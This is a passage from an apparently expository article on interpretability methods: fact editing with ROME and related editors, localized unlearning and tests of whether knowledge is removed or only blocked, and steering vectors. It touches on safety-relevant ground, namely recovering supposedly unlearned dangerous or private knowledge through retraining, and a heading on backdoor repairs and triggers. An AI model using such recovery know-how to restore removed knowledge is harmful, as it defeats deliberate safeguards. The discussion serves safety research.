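success = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

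where p is the probability of the new answer. They then fitted regressions that predicted success from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect at that layer, or from both. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were even slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

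Because inserting a false fact might be the wrong test, Hase and colleagues tried four more editing problems: erasing a fact, strengthening it, making the model give the answer it gives under noise, and making it give the right answer despite the noise. They tested all five with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning (further training, here limited to one layer or five). Tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. The clearest positive relationship was for forcing the right answer under noise, which uses the same kind of input as causal tracing.

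One weakness of the main experiment is that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% explained by the choice of layer probably comes from failures in the last layer. But this can't account for the whole result, because across all the problems and methods, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added almost nothing. The conclusion also held when success was measured on paraphrases.

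Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where information about the subject passes on its way to the answer, while editing shows where a new signal can override that information. Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition in layer 6 can outweigh what layers 15 to 20 contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and only some of them happen to. If so, the old fact may remain in other layers after a successful edit, which matters even more when people use these methods to erase knowledge.

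The location that tracing finds is less certain than it looks, because it depends on the noise used to corrupt the subject. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL is much lower, and hardly stands out, when the subject is swapped for another one instead. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it doesn't normally enter. In the indirect-object task, for instance, duplicate-token head 0.10 normally helps, but noise made it look harmful. They don't call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than noise did. Restoring several neighboring MLP blocks at once also exaggerates the peak, compared with restoring each block separately and adding up the effects.

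Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give reason to doubt that a successful edit confirms the location. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, following earlier work that had chosen 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads because their activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to random heads usually had no noticeable effect. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could for each set, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning without any restriction to particular heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were each enough on their own.

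This experiment didn't involve facts or causal tracing, but the same concern applies to ROME because it also uses gradient descent to find its value v*. Good optimization can make an edit work in many places, including some that had little to do with the original behavior.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

An edit in the "wrong" place would still be useful if the model behaved correctly afterwards. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built the RippleEdits benchmark to test whether models do, and described it in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Each of its 5,000 edits comes with questions about facts that should change as a consequence and facts that shouldn't.

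The table gives example questions about an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. They cover most of their categories, along with ordinary paraphrases and neighboring subjects. The questions are invented, and the percentages show how often a model edited with AlphaEdit answers each kind correctly. Most of the percentages come from *SUIT* (2025), which tested 100 separate edits about well-known subjects.

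| Question | Right answer after the edit | AlphaEdit's success on such questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where would you find the Eiffel Tower? | Rome | 94% | Fang and colleagues |
| Where is La Tour Eiffel? | Rome | 100% | *SUIT* |
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | 21% | *SUIT* |
| Which river runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | The Tiber | 48% | *SUIT* |
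| Which city has the tower that was the world's tallest structure in 1900? | Rome | 0% | *SUIT* |
| When did workers complete the Eiffel Tower? | 1889, as before | 60% | *SUIT* |
| Where is the Louvre? | Paris, as before | 68% | Fang and colleagues |

So a typical edited model would say that the tower is in Rome but might well still say France when asked which country it is in. The figures from the two sources aren't directly comparable, because Fang and colleagues measured theirs after 2,000 edits and checked only which of two answers was more probable. AlphaEdit's lead over older editors on RippleEdits is also weak evidence of progress. MEMIT, one of those older editors, got only 13% of the alias questions right in the same test, but it also kept only 7% of the facts in the category that tests whether existing answers survive, which suggests a more basic failure.

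The model may have learned the tower's city and country as separate facts, because training texts often say that the tower is in France without mentioning Paris. That would explain why the edit changed only the city. Meng and colleagues found that the model also stores the two directions of a fact separately, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. By the same logic, the edited model probably wouldn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked for a landmark in Rome. If a model stores related facts separately, an edit that changes only one of them may still be in the right place.

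In their original tests with three editing methods and five models, Cohen and colleagues also found that the methods often failed to update the consequences of a new fact. Larger models did better, but stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the methods that changed weights.

### Questions that need two steps

Multi-step questions are an especially hard test for edited models. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) edited facts such as who the British prime minister is, then asked questions that depended on them, such as who is married to the British prime minister. GPT-J answered 40.5% of its multi-step questions correctly before editing. After editing with ROME, it could recall 88.3% of the edited facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions that depended on them. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy on those questions to 19.9%.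 *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that performance generally falls as the number of steps increases.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, suggest that an edit can fail on these questions because the edited layer runs too early. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", the model first works out that the building is the Burj Khalifa, and later layers then look up its location. If someone has used ROME to edit layer 5 so that the model places the Burj Khalifa in Spain, the edit responds to the key that the model computes when it reads the building's name. The question doesn't contain that name, and layer 5 has already run by the time the model identifies the building.

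He and colleagues tested this in GPT-J by editing either the first fact in the chain (which building is the tallest) or the second (where that building is). They also asked the model directly about the edited fact, in different words.

| Layers edited | First fact edited: rephrased direct question | First fact edited: two-step question | Second fact edited: rephrased direct question | Second fact edited: two-step question |
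|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

The pattern fits their explanation well. When they edited the second fact in layer 5, the model's accuracy on two-step questions was about a twentieth of its accuracy on the direct question, compared with about a third when they edited it in layer 20. The explanation could also partly explain why step-by-step reasoning helps, since a model that writes out "Burj Khalifa" then processes the name as input and computes the key that the edit depends on.

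But edits to later layers were much worse at handling rephrased questions. He and colleagues suspect that a rephrased prompt produces a more different key in later layers, which means a smaller s in the formula above. Copying the fact into six layers avoids having to choose one, and it roughly doubled average accuracy on two-step questions, from 16.1% for layer 5 alone to 31.6%. But on a separate benchmark, the share of neighboring facts on which the model still preferred the true answer fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's writing became much more repetitive.

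### Complete answers and thousands of edits

Some early examples of open-ended text from edited models were impressive. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Curie was "known for inventing the first vaccine", and it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. Volunteers judged text from models edited with ROME to be more consistent with the new facts than text from models edited with constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

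However, standard tests of editing usually don't let the model write freely. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out that testers inflate the scores by giving the model the correct earlier words of the answer before it predicts each next word, and by cutting off its output at the length of the right answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model replied, "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd." A test that cuts this off after "April 1st" counts it as correct.

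Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods on Llama 2 7B by having the edited models answer ordinary questions in full. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Two methods that store edits in added modules did very badly and lowered the average, while ROME and MEMIT succeeded 58.5% and 55.2% of the time. Not all of the decline is a failure to transfer. On Llama 3 8B, realistic testing lowered ROME's success on the original questions from 98.7% to 69.1%, and rephrasing the questions lowered it further, to 57.0%. The larger drop came before the rephrasing, although the realistic test did add instructions to the prompt.

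Making many edits one after another is a bigger problem. After 1,000 sequential edits, ROME and MEMIT succeeded on at most 0.2% of the edited questions in realistic tests. Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit for sequential editing. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed its main scores and reported success rates of 99.3% on the edited prompts and 93.4% on paraphrases after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B.

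The edited models wrote incoherent text, though. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely bug in the published code for generating text, and replacing that code seemed to fix the problem for unedited models but not for edited ones. They couldn't determine whether the remaining fault lies in the code or in the edits. A model could therefore pass the paraphrase test, which only compares the probabilities of two answers, and still be unable to write a sensible sentence about the new fact.

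Suresh and Hariharan also tested AlphaEdit beyond the 3,000 edits in the original tests. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only about half the time, which is chance level. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back to preferring it 97.8% of the time. This is hard to explain if damage accumulates with each edit, and they leave open whether the recovery is real.

The method doesn't transfer to every kind of model either. It succeeded on 89% of paraphrases in Qwen2.5-3B but only 48% in Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra normalization step after Gemma's MLP blocks, which rescales the edit before it reaches the residual stream. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that result means little because the test barely distinguished Phi-3's true answers from false ones even before editing.

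### What the choice of layer still buys

There is good evidence that localized edits carry over to paraphrases. After single edits with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one on 96.4% of paraphrases, and GPT-J did so on 99.1%. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that GPT-J gave the new answer to 89.7% of paraphrased questions even after 10,000 edits with MEMIT. The paraphrases used for the two ROME figures keep the subject's exact name, so they are a fairly mild test of generalization. But an intervention that works reliably on new sentences about the same subject is still useful, and the update formula explains why it works on them.

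The choice of layer also matters. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, and the edits generalized best at the last token of the subject's name, with a peak at layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the largest average effects. In GPT-J, He and colleagues found that accuracy on rephrased questions fell from 92.5% for edits in layer 5 to 31.7% for edits in layer 20.

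Hase and colleagues don't dispute any of this. In their regressions the layer was by far the best predictor of success, and they credit causal tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token. But they found that tracing a particular fact doesn't help in choosing the layer at which to edit that fact. Someone editing a new model would probably learn more from trial edits in several layers, testing each on rephrased questions, aliases and consequences of the new fact.

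## Unlearning, and whether the knowledge was removed or only blocked

After a successful fact edit, the old fact may still be somewhere in the network. This is a bigger problem when the aim is to get rid of the knowledge. Unlearning tries to make a trained model lose particular knowledge, such as a person's phone number or facts that would help someone build a weapon, without training a new model from scratch. Researchers define the task with a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep.

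Most unlearning methods are a kind of further training. One of the simplest, Gradient Difference, minimizes

L = −L(forget) + α L(retain),

where each term on the right measures how badly the model predicts that set, and α controls how much the retained knowledge counts. Another common method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), pushes a layer's activations toward a random direction on forget examples and holds them at their old values on retain examples. Localized unlearning applies a method like these to a few chosen components, in the hope of doing less damage elsewhere.

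### Telling removal from blocking

If a model stops answering the forget prompts, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the weights with its usual route to the output blocked. A different question format or a little more training can open another route to blocked knowledge, but a model that has lost a fact has to learn it again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. They consider questions whose answers nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure removes the information if and only if

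I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

I is the mutual information, which is zero when knowing the weights after unlearning would not help anyone work out the answer.

Researchers can't directly calculate whether a large model's weights still contain the knowledge, so they test whether it comes back. They unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain the model on some of them, and ask about the others. Retraining can't teach the model those other facts, so if it starts answering correctly, they must still have been in its weights. For knowledge learned in pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after each of the three unlearning methods tested.

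They also tried the test on a model in which they knew the facts were only blocked. They taught the model made-up birthdays by training the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, close to the 31% that a model without this knowledge could reach. Retraining on other birthdays from the forget set raised it to 83%.

A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because if a network blocks each fact in a different place, unblocking some might not unblock the rest. Testing on invented facts can also make unlearning look more effective than it is. When Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning, the test recovered less than 35% of the accuracy after two of the three unlearning methods. They suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and therefore easier to undo.

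### Unlearning where the model looks facts up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of choosing where to unlearn. The first, called output tracing, uses causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching, to pick the components with the largest effect on the model's answer. The second relies on an account of factual recall much like the one Meng and colleagues proposed. In this account, early MLP blocks add facts to the subject's vector (the lookup stage), then later attention heads and MLP blocks turn the relevant fact into an answer (the extraction stage).

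In the second approach, Guo and colleagues trained only the lookup MLPs. They found these for a dataset of 1,567 athletes using probes, simple classifiers trained to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations. The probes' accuracy rose sharply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, depending on the model, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. The facts in their other dataset, CounterFact, were too varied for probes, so they first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, and then the MLPs that affect the answer through those components.

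The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, with the same number of trainable parameters whether the components were chosen by output tracing, by lookup or at random. In one task, the models had to forget the sport of every basketball player. Training used prompts of the form "[athlete] plays the sport of", and a separate test offered four sports as multiple-choice options.

| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes, original prompt |
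|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 77% | 100% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20% | 85% | 100% |
| Lookup MLPs | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 28% | 99% |
| Whole model | 0% | 20% | 99% |
| Random components | 95% | 82% | 98% |

(The figures show how often the model gave the athlete's true sport.)

Unlearning with attribution patching seems perfect on the original prompt, but the model still picks the right sport 77% of the time when given the options. Training the lookup MLPs works much better, though only somewhat better than training the whole model. A model can also pass this task fairly easily without forgetting anything about individual athletes. Nobody in the retain set plays basketball, so the model can learn never to answer "basketball". That could explain why some scores fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

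A second task avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues randomly chose 16 or 64 athletes from three sports and trained the models to give a wrong sport for each. Only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where the models chose the new answer more than 40% more often than with the other localizations. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

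On CounterFact, lookup edits again did best with multiple-choice questions. The recovery test didn't distinguish between the localizations, because it restored at most 7% of the accuracy for any of them.

### Why blocking extraction should fail

The account of factual recall explains these results. Suppose one group of extraction heads completes sentences and another handles multiple-choice questions. Changing the first group stops the model from completing "plays the sport of" correctly, but the athlete's vector still contains "basketball", and the second group can still use it. Retraining should also undo the change easily. The same extraction heads serve many athletes, so retraining them on half of the athletes also restores the answers for the other half.

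If the lookup MLPs no longer add the sport to the athlete's vector, no extraction head can find it there, whatever the question's format. Relearning one athlete's sport also shouldn't restore another's, because the model has to look up each athlete separately. The birthday experiment is like blocked extraction, because the first half of the network still contained the birthdays and retraining brought them back.

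Guo and colleagues used probes to test directly whether the edited models still contained the original knowledge. After output-tracing edits, probes could still identify the original sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After lookup edits, probes identified it less often than after edits based on any other localization. But this comparison somewhat favors the lookup edits, because the researchers had used probes to choose which layers to train.

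The evidence that output tracing selects extraction components is also mixed. For 16 CounterFact edits, attribution patching selected 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs and only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs, which fits the explanation. But causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction parameters and 36% of the lookup parameters, so its poor results need a further explanation. Perhaps training changes the extraction components first when both are available.

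In the recovery test on athletes, training the whole model, all MLPs or random components did nearly as well as training the lookup MLPs. So the experiments give strong evidence that a poor localization can make unlearning fragile, but weaker evidence that the lookup MLPs are the best place to intervene. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing doesn't help in choosing where to edit, but they didn't test a localization based on an account of the mechanism, so their finding is compatible with these results.

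### Storing a fact or passing it on

Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, tried to separate storage from transmission more directly. They took models that answer questions about pictures and trained them on the faces and biographies of invented people. Causal tracing found strong effects in MLP blocks in the early and middle layers and in later attention layers. To see which of these stored the information, they copied weights from a model that had learned about the people into one that hadn't. Copying only the MLP weights restored about 80% as much as copying both kinds, while copying only the attention weights restored 58% as much.

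They then used the same unlearning method on different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Layers trained | Correct answers about people to forget | Correct answers about people to retain |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84% | 83% |
| MLPs with the largest tracing effects | 50% | 77% |
| Attention layers around the tracing peak | 74% | 77% |
| Random MLPs | 1% | 1% |

The two middle rows are the most useful comparison because both versions kept the same amount of other knowledge. Training the MLPs removed far more of the target knowledge than training the attention layers, so the attention layers were not a good place for unlearning despite their strong tracing effect. The last row is harder to interpret because the training ruined the model, and a gentler version might not have.

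Ko and colleagues' full method also preserves answers about things like clothing and backgrounds. In a recovery test, accuracy on forgotten people rose by 2.3 percentage points on average after this method, compared with 4.3 to 19.7 for four others. These results come from single runs, and the researchers say the test doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

In another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the MLP layers that matter most are 0 to 5 when a question gives the person's name and 7 to 12 when it shows their face. Unlearning in only one of these ranges could leave the model able to answer the other kind of question.

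### Unlearning in the right place and in a random place

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked whether even perfect localization would help with unlearning. They worked with value vectors, the columns of the MLP matrix W that ROME edits. An MLP block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by one neuron's activation.

Researchers tested three published methods for finding the value vectors that hold the target knowledge. They used questions and answers about fictitious authors, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct as the models. For each method, they restricted unlearning to the top 10% of vectors and compared the result with unlearning restricted to a random 10%. Because stronger unlearning usually harms retained knowledge too, they measured the full trade-off between forgetting and retention. Random vectors gave a better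 trade-off than all three methods in both models.

The methods might simply have chosen the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues set up an experiment in which they knew the right ones:

1. They trained a model on the retain set.
2. They picked 10% of its value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They unlearned the forget set by changing either exactly those vectors or a different random 10%.

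They tried this with four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the trade-off. The difference between the right vectors and the random ones was not statistically significant in any of the 16 comparisons, and every p-value was above 0.3. They also trained each layer's MLP output to match that of the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. Random vectors could do this about as well as the right ones.

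Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't require changing one particular set of parameters. This makes sense for a model's behavior, because a block's output is a sum, so changing some vectors can cancel the contribution of others. But in the random condition, the vectors that learned the forget set never change. Unlearning there can't have removed the information by Deeb and Roger's definition, whatever its scores. The experiment therefore shows that the trade-off between forgetting and retention can't distinguish removal from blocking. Lee and colleagues didn't run a recovery test, so it remains unknown whether unlearning in the right place would survive one better.

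The result may also not apply to every kind of knowledge. The experiments covered only MLPs, and they confined the forget set to a few vectors by freezing everything else, which ordinary training doesn't do.

### Personal data in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also trained knowledge into known weights, but they included a test of whether it comes back. They continued pretraining two models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, on a mixture of ordinary text and data about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them.

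Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the data to forget and the data to keep were in different weights. Boglioni and colleagues included only people whose details the models had memorized, and tested email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers. They chose the weights in advance so that they would know the right answer without relying on another localization method, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

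The researchers compared four methods. AlphaEdit and MemFlex change selected parts of the model, while SimNPO, a leading method based on further training, can change all of it. For OracleGrad, the researchers supply the location of the weights that hold the forget set, and the method uses Gradient Difference to change only those weights.

To measure how well each method found the right weights, they scored every weight by how much the method changed it, or by how far the method reversed the change made when they planted the data. They calculated the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. For example, if two right weights score 0.3 and 0.1, and two others score 0.2 and 0, the right weight scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random changes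 would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1.

These are the results for email addresses in the 1B model:

| Method | Forget set still reproduced | Retain set still reproduced | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

(The percentages show the share of tokens that match the correct answer.)

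SimNPO does well when judged by the model's outputs, but its changes barely distinguish the weights that hold the data from the rest. The AUCs were almost the same for the other kinds of data and for the 7B model. SimNPO also seriously damaged the larger model's general knowledge. After unlearning email addresses, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell by 28.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad.

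OracleGrad's high AUC is expected, since it could change only the right weights. It matters more whether changing the right weights makes the unlearning last. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's data and then asked it repeatedly about the people in the forget set. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO leaked more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many.

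For phone and driver's license numbers, however, SimNPO held up as well as OracleGrad in this test, even though its AUC was barely above chance. With MemFlex, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers. Precise localization is therefore not always necessary to keep data from resurfacing, at least in a fairly simple test. The data that leaked with SimNPO and with OracleGrad often came from the same people, so some of the data may just be harder to unlearn.

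### What the planted data can settle

A low AUC means that a method was unselective, not that it failed to remove the data. A method that scrambled every weight would destroy the personal data along with everything else, yet its AUC would be about 0.5. The LACUNA design also puts methods that choose whole matrices or layers at a disadvantage, because the right weights are scattered at random and every matrix that could hold them has roughly the same share. Boglioni and colleagues tried to allow for this by also measuring precision within the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can change, but the scores didn't improve.

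OracleGrad's better results suggest that current methods fail partly because they localize poorly, and that localized unlearning could work if researchers knew where to apply it. But SimNPO and OracleGrad also use different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole difference. A fairer test would run Gradient Difference on the right weights and on an equal number of random ones, then check how much data resurfaces after each. Lee and colleagues compared locations this way and Boglioni and colleagues tested recovery, but neither group did both.

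Some evidence suggests that current methods also leave the relevant weights mostly unchanged when researchers haven't planted the knowledge. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, studied vectors in a model's weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. This fits the view that the location of an intervention matters, though the result depends on having found the right vectors.

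A developer who wants to remove knowledge from an ordinary model doesn't have the information OracleGrad uses. Boglioni and colleagues knew which weights held the data only because they had put it there, and they acknowledge that ordinary models may not store a memory in any small set of weights. Where a memory is stored could also change during training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that circuits found before further training go out of date as the weights change. It suggests that localization has looked useful for unlearning mainly because researchers tested it on factual knowledge in MLP blocks, where circuits move less. Lee and colleagues found no advantage even there, but they measured only the trade-off between forgetting and retention.

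### Choosing the location before training

Developers could avoid the search by deciding in advance where a model will store dangerous or private knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a method called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which does this during pretraining. For a model that should later lose its knowledge of biology, it works as follows:

1. Biology articles update only a small set of weights reserved for biology.
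2. On a sample of other articles, the model trains with the reserved weights switched off, so it learns to manage without them.
3. After training, the developers delete the reserved weights.

The researchers then trained the model on biology again and counted the steps it needed to match a model trained on all the data. It needed 350 steps, the same as a model trained on data with the biology carefully filtered out. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed only 50. By this measure, deleting the reserved weights worked about as well as never teaching the model biology. However, the SGTM model was somewhat worse at general knowledge than models trained on filtered data.

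The way a model organizes its knowledge also affects how much damage ordinary unlearning does. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used SGTM for different fractions of training to produce six small models whose representations of biology were separated from those of other subjects to different degrees. They then applied three standard unlearning methods instead of deleting the reserved weights. None of these methods used information about how the models had been trained.

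For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the most separate representations lost only about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separate model under two of the unlearning methods. Under the third, the least separate model lost about 1.3 times as much as the most separate ones, a difference small enough to be noise. SGTM might have changed other things about the models too, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout. So the side effects of unlearning the same facts with the same method can depend heavily on how the model was originally trained.

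## Steering vectors and backdoor repairs on new prompts and triggers

Like unlearning, steering vectors and backdoor repairs start from two sets of inputs. A steering vector comes from comparing prompts that show a behavior with prompts that don't, and a typical backdoor repair relies on inputs that contain a known trigger. The intervention can also capture any other difference between the two sets. If the model produces the behavior through a different mechanism on some other kind of input, comparing these two sets won't reveal that mechanism.

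### Making a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to make some behavior more likely. The weights don't change. The most common recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition, uses multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. To make a model more short-sighted, researchers run each question x twice, once followed by the letter of the short-sighted answer (y⁺) and once by the letter of the patient one (y⁻). They save the activation a at the answer letter in one layer, and average the differences over all N questions:

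v = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)].

To steer the model on a new prompt, they replace the activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + λv,

where λ sets the strength. A negative λ should push the model away from the behavior. Both runs contain the same question, so most of its content should cancel out. What remains is the difference between giving one answer and giving the other in this particular format, and researchers hope that this difference represents the behavior.

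### Opposite effects within one dataset

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran the first broad test of whether steering vectors work reliably. They used 40 datasets, mostly about personality traits and attitudes, with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the other answer, at seven values of the steering multiplier λ from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of the line fitted to these points is the question's steerability. A line that rises from −1 at λ = −1 to 3 at λ = 1 has a slope of 2. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

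Steerability varied widely between questions in every dataset, and in several datasets it was negative for almost half of the questions. These questions were new but of the same kind as those used to find the vector, so the problem arose even without a change in format.

The answer format explains part of the variation in how well steering works. Some vectors worked better when the answer showing the target behavior was labeled "A", others when it was labeled "B", and many worked better when it was "Yes" than when it was "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the training data, so the vectors should not have favored any of them. Correcting the model's general preference for one letter wouldn't remove this bias, because the bias is in how much steering changes the answer. They suspect that such vectors partly encode features of the multiple-choice format instead of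 the behavior. In many datasets, though, most of the variation was unexplained.

### Instructions that encourage or discourage the behavior

To test the vectors on new prompts, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). They applied vectors from the plain questions to questions preceded by an instruction. They also applied vectors from prompts that encouraged the behavior to prompts that discouraged it, and vice versa.

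Steering usually worked well under the new conditions on the same datasets where it had worked well under the original ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. But a rank correlation would be perfect even if every effect shrank by half. Steering was weaker on average under the new conditions, especially in Qwen. For several behaviors, the vector that had worked on plain questions largely failed under some of the new instructions.

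Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt, though the relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behavior and the success of transfer). This is a practical problem because people mostly want to steer a model toward something it doesn't already do.

The same datasets tended to steer well in both models, so Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, but two models are a narrow basis for that conclusion. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that the results varied substantially. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) compared 50 behaviors, from personality traits to imitations of public figures, and found that the response to steering also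 depended on the type of behavior. As λ increased, the behavior first became stronger and then weaker, so a higher λ can't always make up for a vector that transfers poorly.

### Seven ways to make the same vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, kept the test questions in one format and changed the prompts that produced the vector. Each prompt included one or more of the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples. This gives seven types of prompt, because a prompt with none of the three would provide no contrast. They made one vector from each type of prompt for each of 36 datasets, using Llama-2-7B-Chat.

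All seven types worked on average, and none was clearly the best. However, about a third of the test questions moved in the wrong direction, with a range from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. (Any drop in the logit difference counts here, so many of these questions may have kept the same answer.)

The vectors themselves were often quite different. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Vectors for the same behavior, made from the same questions but different types of prompt, had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer follow-up that appeared online in 2026, attributes some of this variation to the token at which researchers record the activation, since a model that is about to choose an answer is doing something different from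 a model that has just read one.

In the follow-up, the same datasets tended to be easy to steer across many types of prompt, with correlations above 0.8. The correlations were much lower for individual questions, and negative for some pairs of prompt types. Two vectors can therefore have the same average effect but fail on different prompts.

### When the differences disagree

A steering vector is an average of activation differences, and Braun and colleagues found that it works better when those differences point in similar directions. An invented two-dimensional example shows why. Each dataset has three questions, and every activation difference a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻) has length 5. For simplicity, suppose that steering changes the logit difference on a question by the dot product of the steering vector and that question's activation difference.

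| Question | Dataset A: difference | Dataset A: effect of steering | Dataset B: difference | Dataset B: effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 17.3 | (4, 3) | 4 |
| 2 | (4, −3) | 17.3 | (4, −3) | 4 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 21.7 | (−5, 0) | −5 |
| Average | (4.33, 0) | 18.8 | (1, 0) | 1 |

In the bottom row, the first two entries in the difference columns are the steering vectors, (4.33, 0) for dataset A and (1, 0) for dataset B. In dataset A, the differences have an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the vector, and steering works on every question. In dataset B, the average is 0.2. The third difference there cancels most of the other two, leaving a short vector that pushes the third question the wrong way. A larger λ would strengthen all three effects, including the push in the wrong direction.

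The average effect in this example is always the squared length of the vector, so it can't be negative even if the differences point in very different directions. This may partly explain why all seven types of prompt worked on average. An average improvement on the kind of question that produced the vector is weak evidence that the vector represents one consistent behavior.

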